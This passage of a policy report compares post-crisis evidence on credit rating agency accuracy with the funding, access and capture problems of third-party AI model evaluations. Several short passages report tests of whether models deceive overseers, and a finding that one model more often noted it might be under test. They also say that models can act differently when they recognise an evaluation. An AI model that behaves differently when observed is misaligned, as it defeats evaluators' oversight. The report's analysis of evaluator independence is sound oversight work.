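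DeHaan's evidence on overall accuracy is stronger because it includes missed defaults and the ranking of borrowers. The claim that agencies became stricter is also still fairly well supported. Four of deHaan's six tests of rating levels showed lower ratings for comparable companies, and the other two showed no change. Agencies can become both stricter and more accurate if their earlier ratings were too high.

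### S&P compared with an investor-paid agency

Another way to adjust for the economy is to compare two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Francesca Toscano did this with S&P and Egan-Jones, according to the Mike Ilitch School of Business (*Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*). After Dodd-Frank, S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's, especially for companies that were large, issued many bonds or were performing badly. S&P's ratings were also less likely to change by several notches at once or to reverse.

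Large companies bring in the most fees, so S&P had the most reason to please them. If S&P became stricter with those companies in particular, it may have been responding less to commercial pressure. But fewer large rating changes and reversals are better evidence of stability than of accuracy, since an agency could avoid both by never changing a rating.

Egan-Jones is also an imperfect benchmark. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit investors who want the extra income and a low capital charge. If Egan-Jones became more generous while S&P stayed the same, S&P would look stricter. Still, in a more recent comparison, Qin and Zhou also found S&P stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which makes it less likely that Toscano's result is due to chance.

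### Competition for commercial mortgage securities

The record is worse in structured securities, where issuers had put agencies under the most pressure before the crisis. Smaller agencies, including DBRS and Kroll, took business from the three large ones in commercial mortgage-backed securities around 2013 and 2014. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that investors thought the smaller agencies' ratings were too generous, and that banks avoided Moody's after it demanded more protection against losses in the riskiest securities.

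Flynn and Ghent found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, which supports the investors. The difference was especially large for interest-only tranches, which receive leftover interest from the loan pool but no principal. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* also finds that the established agencies became more generous where newcomers had a larger share, although it calls this evidence only suggestive. The finding is notable because the established agencies had badly damaged reputations and fewer fees to win by inflating ratings than in the boom, both of which should have encouraged restraint.

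S&P's exclusion from part of the CMBS market is the clearest test of how an agency behaves when it needs business. After S&P pulled its ratings from a deal in July 2011 because its calculations were inconsistent, banks hired it for no new "fusion" deals for more than a year. These deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones, made up roughly a third of the market.

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's grades with Moody's and Fitch's grades for the same tranches, which controls for loan quality. S&P had not been more generous than the other two before it lost the business. Afterwards, its ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than theirs. The gap was larger for big deals and for banks that issued often, as one would expect if S&P was trying to win customers. There was no such gap in other kinds of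 CMBS, where S&P had kept its market position.

An average increase of 0.1 to 0.3 notches is equivalent to raising one to three tranches in ten by one notch. The average may understate the change, because many tranches had AAA ratings from every agency that rated them, and S&P could not rate those any higher. A lenient agency can also agree to a larger AAA tranche, which a comparison of grades does not capture.

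Rating shopping could explain part of the gap, since S&P's ratings are visible only on deals where a bank chose to hire it. A bank with doubts about S&P would have hired it mainly when S&P's preliminary view was favorable. But S&P probably did ease its standards, because some investors criticized the new criteria it published in 2012 as too lenient at the time. The easing seems to have helped S&P win back business. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) reports that it coincided with a partial recovery in the number of deals S&P rated.

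According to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*, S&P's return in 2016 after a year-long ban revived investors' fear that agencies would compete by lowering their standards.

### Corporate loans in the 2020 recession

The pandemic tested the ratings of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are backed by loans to companies. Griffin and Nickerson (2023), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, studied 1,185 CLOs worth $591 billion and issued between 2014 and 2019. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the underlying loans but only 2% of the tranches by value, and almost all the downgraded tranches were junior.

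The agencies' own methods implied many more downgrades of senior tranches than the agencies made, so these tranches' protection against losses does not fully explain why so few were downgraded. The guidance Moody's published on how its ratings respond to weaker loans implied downgrades for 9.2% of AAA tranches, but neither Moody's nor S&P downgraded any. Among 394 deals that S&P rated, 12.5% of the AAA tranches failed S&P's model test for that grade in June, and 8% still failed it in August.

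Griffin and Nickerson looked for innocent explanations. The loans' prices moved together more than before, which suggests that the loans had not become less likely to default together. The deals had not built up extra protection since they were issued. The managers who choose the loans helped by selling weaker loans and switching to ones that would be repaid sooner. Without those trades, 18.8% of the AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test in August.

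S&P kept the 8% of tranches that still failed after all the trading at AAA for reasons outside its model. It may have had good reason to wait before downgrading them, since the Federal Reserve had announced support for corporate debt in the spring and prices recovered quickly. But downgrading AAA tranches might also have discouraged investors from buying new CLOs, which would have cost the agencies fees.

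The study doesn't compare its CLOs with any from before the reforms, so it can't show whether agencies had improved. It found that agencies still overrode their models in the issuers' favor, as Griffin and Tang had reported for CDOs before 2008.

### Lower ratings for European banks

The European evidence mostly concerns banks. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) follows the ratings that the three large agencies gave to 758 financial institutions in 27 countries from 2006 to June 2016. It looks for changes in July 2011, when ESMA took over supervision, and in May 2013, when the EU made it easier to sue agencies.

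| Compared with the period before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.36 times as high | 1.51 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.47 times as high | 2.00 times as high |

Banks rarely go bankrupt in Europe because governments tend to rescue them. The study therefore also counted a government rescue or a forced merger as a failure. It classified a speculative-grade rating as a false warning only if the bank did not fail within the following year.

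Before July 2011, a bank's share price fell by an average of about 0.6% relative to the market around bad news from a rating agency. Afterwards it did not fall. Upgrades may have become more informative. After July 2011, a bank's share price rose by an average of 1.65% when an agency upgraded the bank without signaling it in advance, but that figure comes from only 24 upgrades.

Jones and colleagues conclude that agencies lowered their ratings because they feared regulators. The drop was no larger in countries where the agencies faced less competition, though it should have been if they were mainly protecting their reputations. This differs from the American finding, although the researchers had to measure competition by S&P's market share because Fitch was already strong in European banking.

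The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole result to the regulation. The study adjusts separately for every country in every year, so its estimate for July 2011 comes from comparing the first half of that year with the second. The eurozone debt crisis became much worse for banks in the second half, and the annual accounts in the model would not yet have shown it. An agency that reacted to the crisis would therefore appear to have reacted to ESMA. The result also held with looser adjustments, but those do less to separate the effect of the regulation from that of the debt crisis.

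American researchers treated weaker reactions to downgrades as a sign that ratings had become less informative. But the EU wanted investors to stop reacting mechanically to downgrades, so by that standard the weaker reactions could count as a success.

### How much the reforms had to do with it

The timing of the improvement in American corporate ratings is the best evidence that Dodd-Frank did not cause it. Ranking accuracy had already reached 0.930 in the two years before July 2009 and was slightly lower afterwards. The SEC praised agencies in 2008 for making changes that its rules did not yet require. Earlier research that deHaan cites found a similar improvement from 2002, after the Enron scandal and several years before Congress gave the SEC formal powers over agencies.

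Scandal and the threat of regulation may therefore improve the accuracy of ratings more than the rules that follow. Any such improvement could fade once investors trust ratings again, as it does in the model of Mathis and colleagues.

The timing of the change gives somewhat stronger support to the view that Dodd-Frank made agencies too cautious. Dimitrov and colleagues estimated a larger shift toward lower ratings in industries where Fitch was weak as they moved the start of the post-reform period from July 2009, when the first bill appeared, to the signing of the Act a year later. This is consistent with a growing fear of liability, but other changes around mid-2010 could also explain it.

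Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the reforms failed because regulators repeatedly thwarted Congress's intent. The SEC's retreat on expert liability supports this view. If he is right, studies of Dodd-Frank partly measure the effects of a law that was never fully applied. But agencies could not have known in July 2010 how courts and regulators would use the new provisions, so the Act might have frightened them at first even if it had little effect later.

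Removing ratings from federal rules could also have weakened the market's reaction to downgrades, because a downgrade matters less to a bond's price if it no longer forces regulated investors to hold more capital or sell. *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) finds that after Dodd-Frank companies were less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, and that third ratings moved markets much less. The removal of ratings from the rules can explain only part of the weaker reaction to downgrades, because several of the rule changes came after the study of Dodd-Frank ends in May 2012.

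### Recent default records

The agencies' recent record on corporate ratings looks good. S&P missed one default in 2024, which is consistent with deHaan's finding of very few missed defaults after the crisis. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since S&P counts companies and deHaan counts bonds.

There is less evidence on structured securities. KBRA has published a study of 13 years of its own CMBS ratings, a period that includes the pandemic, higher interest rates and the decline in demand for offices. Its investment-grade ratings were more stable than its speculative ones, and much of the deterioration in the lower grades came in the last four years. This is consistent with accurate ratings but is weak evidence of them, because a lenient agency's top ratings would also be more stable than its bottom ones, and an agency can keep a rating stable by not downgrading it.

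Mortgage securities issued since the reforms have not faced a national fall in house prices like the one that began in 2006, so their low default rate so far is poor evidence that their ratings would prove accurate in one. Studies from 2026 found that private letter ratings of bonds held by insurers were too high on average, so an improvement in public corporate ratings does not mean that ratings inflation has ended.

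The confidence in the table concerns whether the result is real, not whether the reforms caused it.

| Market | Measure | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | Ranking by risk of default | Better from 2007 onward | Fairly high |
| US companies | Missed defaults | Down from 27.1% of defaults to none | Moderate, because a few companies may account for the early figure |
| US companies | False warnings | More or fewer, depending on the study | Low |
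| US companies | Price fall after a downgrade | Down from 1.023% to 0.654% | Fairly high, but not as a sign of worse ratings |
| CMBS | New agencies' grades | Higher than established agencies' grades | Fairly high |
| CMBS | S&P's grades after its exclusion | 0.1 to 0.3 notches above its rivals' | Fairly high |
| CLOs | Downgrades in 2020 | Far fewer than the agencies' methods implied | High for the gap, low for the motive |
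| European banks | Rating levels | Lower after 2011 and again after 2013 | Fairly high |
| European banks | False warnings | Odds 1.47 to 2.00 times as high | Moderate, because of the debt crisis |

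## The same payment problem in evaluations of AI models

AI companies often let outside organizations test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release, and sometimes pay them. Writers on AI governance cite credit rating agencies as a warning about this arrangement. Payment is a smaller problem than it was in rating mortgage securities, because some of the best-known evaluators refuse developers' money. But developers decide who may test an unreleased model, which gives them influence even over evaluators they don't pay.

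### What an outside evaluation involves

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's findings about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of external testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team runs its own tests on an early version of the model. In a methodology review, the team checks the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and report how much it helped.

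Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Some groups received versions with fewer safeguards, because safeguards can hide abilities that an attacker might recover. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

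An evaluation usually produces a report rather than a grade. In October 2026 Apollo Research, which specializes in testing for deception, reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors. Apollo was less confident in this finding than it would have liked, because the model's output mentioned more often that it might be in a test.

### How four evaluators are funded

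OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Barnes had written earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR would accept such donations within limits, for example if they made up less than half its funding. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates.

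Donations can support a substantial organization. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But people who donate because they fear an AI catastrophe may value an alarming result more than a reassuring one. An evaluator funded by donations could therefore face pressure to report alarming results, the opposite of the pressure on a rating agency to give favorable ratings.

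Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome and separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

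Product sales may turn out to be a bigger conflict of interest for evaluators than evaluation fees. Indian rating agencies rated companies more generously when those companies also bought other services from them. Apollo would face a similar temptation if it sold monitoring tools to developers whose models it evaluates, and the norms it published in 2025 don't mention product sales.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses the arrangement in every public report. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to conceal unfavorable results.

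FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, charges developers market rates where practical so as not to subsidize them, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It limits its combined revenue from all for-profit developers to 10% of its total. This is much stricter than the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies, which applies to each client separately, so an agency could get 99% of its revenue from 11 issuers that each paid 9%. However, FAR.AI signs confidentiality agreements that often keep it from discussing its tests of unreleased models.

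Governments also pay for evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. A publicly funded evaluator doesn't depend on fees from developers, but the institute still needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

### What AI writers take from the rating agencies

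The comparison goes back at least to 2020. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license several private regulators and require each AI company to buy regulation from one of them, which the company could choose and later replace. The government would set the results that regulators had to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and could revoke the license of a regulator whose clients fell short. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, since all would have to meet the same standard.

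Under this plan, the company being examined would still choose and pay its examiner, which is the feature that reformers of the rating agencies most wanted to remove. Clark and Hadfield call the rating agencies "a cautionary tale" but put most of the blame on weak government oversight. They conclude that a government needs the money and independence to supervise private regulators, should protect competition among them, and must be able to carry out a threat to punish one, which the SEC would struggle to do to Moody's or S&P.

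The advice on oversight and punishment fits the history of ratings well. The advice on competition is more doubtful, because competition among rating agencies seems to have inflated some ratings. Clark and Hadfield can answer that competition does no harm if the government measures results properly. That could work for cars, which have enough accidents to count, but a government can't compare regulators by counting how often a model helps to cause a pandemic.

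Brundage and colleagues focus more on the fee. They want auditors to have deep access to companies' private information, and argue that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough. An auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or access to the next model, if its report is harsh. Paying rating agencies upfront has the same weakness, since an agency may still expect to lose an issuer's future business if its rating is low.

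In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money: insurers, funding pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well each works, but in January they called for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. Staff of METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company contributed to the paper, and some of them could gain from a larger market for audits or insurance.

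They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Life insurers also lose money on bad bonds, yet some sought generous ratings because these lowered their capital charges. A company insuring AI models might behave better as long as no regulation rewards it for a favorable audit. But it would still care only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $500 million. The expected harm is $50 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000, which may not justify a thorough audit.

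A levy would avoid that problem. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $100 million a year from developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling the money would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. But the Forum represents the companies that evaluators would test, so someone else would have to choose which evaluators to fund.

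*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where mistakes could badly harm outsiders and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests. It also suggests a pool of auditors that a public body would appoint, much like the assignment board for ratings that the US Senate voted for in 2010. The study didn't measure how well the nine systems worked, so its evidence shows only what governments usually do.

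### A simulation of evaluator capture

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate what happens when developers pay the organization that scores their models. The small experiment is in the appendix of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which is mainly about whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret.

The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers and funders respond. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in others, fixed rules determine those decisions. The researchers set each simulated model's true abilities, so they can compare its published score with how well it serves customers.

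The simulation modeled capture by turning the evaluator into a business. A developer could pay to submit up to ten entries per round, and the evaluator published the best score. Paying developers also received early information about how new tests would be scored.

An AI developer can do something similar to rating shopping by testing many versions of a model with one evaluator and publishing only the best score. A bond issuer instead takes one bond to several agencies. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, before it released Llama 4.

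In the two runs where language models made the decisions, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. Developers also spent a smaller share of their budgets on safety, by about one percentage point. Market concentration fell in these runs but rose on average in 30 runs with fixed rules, and the researchers consider neither change established.

Two runs are too few to show how large the effect is, and the wider gap is to be expected, because reporting the best of several noisy scores raises the published result. The researchers also removed the usual delay in publishing scores, which made the effect stronger. The simulation has only one evaluator, which matters more for the comparison with rating agencies. Developers can't leave it for a more lenient one, and it has no reputation for honesty to lose. The experiment tests a form of shopping, but not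 whether an evaluator would soften its judgment to keep a client. Dave and colleagues fairly describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses.

### Laws that require outside evaluation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers that follow the code comply with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

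Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first US state to require independent audits of leading developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, who must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The auditor must also get access to all the materials it needs.

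The developer still chooses its auditor. It must also pay the state an assessment, but Cooley (2026) says this money supports the administration of the law, so it is not a pool for paying auditors. An Illinois developer could therefore approach several qualified auditors and hire the one it expected to be most lenient, as an issuer can with rating agencies.

The audits also share a limit with SEC examinations. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that promises little and does it could therefore pass, while one that misses some of the demanding tests it set itself could fail. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for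 five years afterward.

New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in its AI safety law, but the requirement was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU center.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. The other requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting assessments needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, and a software trade association opposed them, saying they would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

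An official register of auditors can shut out new competitors, as the SEC's list of rating agencies did for decades. It also doesn't settle who should choose among the registered auditors.

### Ratings and AI evaluations compared

| | Credit ratings | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The issuer | The developer, before release |
| Who pays | Mostly issuers | Developers, donors and governments |
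| Who controls access | The issuer controls private data | The developer controls unreleased models |
| Who controls publication | The agency, once the issuer has hired it | The developer can often limit it |
| Repeat business | Future deals | Future contracts and access |
| Legal value of a good result | Lower capital charges for investors | Little so far |
| Later evidence of error | Defaults and losses | Occasional incidents |
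| Common scale | Roughly comparable letter grades | None |

The most important difference between rating bonds and evaluating AI models is access. A rating agency can rate a company's bonds from public accounts without being hired, as Egan-Jones did, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR therefore removes only part of developers' influence by refusing their money.

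Early access to the next model can tempt an evaluator that charges nothing, just as fees tempt a rating agency. Few companies build the most advanced models, so losing access to one would seriously hurt an evaluator, much as losing a large mortgage arranger hurt a rating agency. Evaluators may therefore soften a conclusion without changing any numbers. There is no good measure of how often this happens.

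Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat results from unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These are legitimate concerns, but a developer could also use the right of approval to suppress an unwelcome finding. The public would not see that finding, just as it does not see a preliminary rating that an issuer rejected.

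Evaluators can negotiate better terms. For a 2026 report on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

A developer also has less control over access once it releases a model. Any customer can then test it, and the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts exempt results on publicly available versions from at least some confidentiality rules. The SEC intended its program for unsolicited ratings as a similar check, but few agencies used it. Outside testing of released models is much more common, but it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or unreleased versions without safeguards.

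It has also helped that a favorable evaluation has no legal value. It doesn't lower anybody's capital charge, so a developer has usually gained from one only if customers, officials or the public trusted the evaluator. That gives evaluators a reason to protect their reputations. This will change in Illinois in 2028, when the state will require developers to have an audit, whether or not anyone trusts the auditor.

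### No default record and no common scale

Defaults eventually give investors some idea of whether ratings were too high, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable for the most serious risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and nobody uses it to make one over the next year. The evaluator may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. By the end of that year, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

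A test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier to trust than one showing that it doesn't. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test clearly has that ability, but when a model fails, a more skilled tester might have gotten it to succeed, especially since evaluators often have only a few days or weeks. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, as Apollo suspected with Gemini 4 Argon. Credit rating agencies don't have this last problem, because a pool of mortgages doesn't change its behavior when it is examined.

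Leniency is harder to detect in AI evaluations because they have no common scale, so nobody can compare two evaluators' grades as economists compared those of Moody's and S&P. AI evaluators test for different dangers, score them differently, and often don't state the standard for passing. A lenient evaluator could choose easier tests or put less effort into bringing out a model's abilities, and no inflated grade would reveal it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", but these measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not whether the model is safe.

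AI evaluations are easier to check than credit ratings in one respect, because a second evaluator can run the same test on the same model, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. Small changes to the model or the set-up can alter the result, so evaluators would need to record both carefully. Repeating the test could then expose a false score, but it wouldn't show whether the test measured the right danger.
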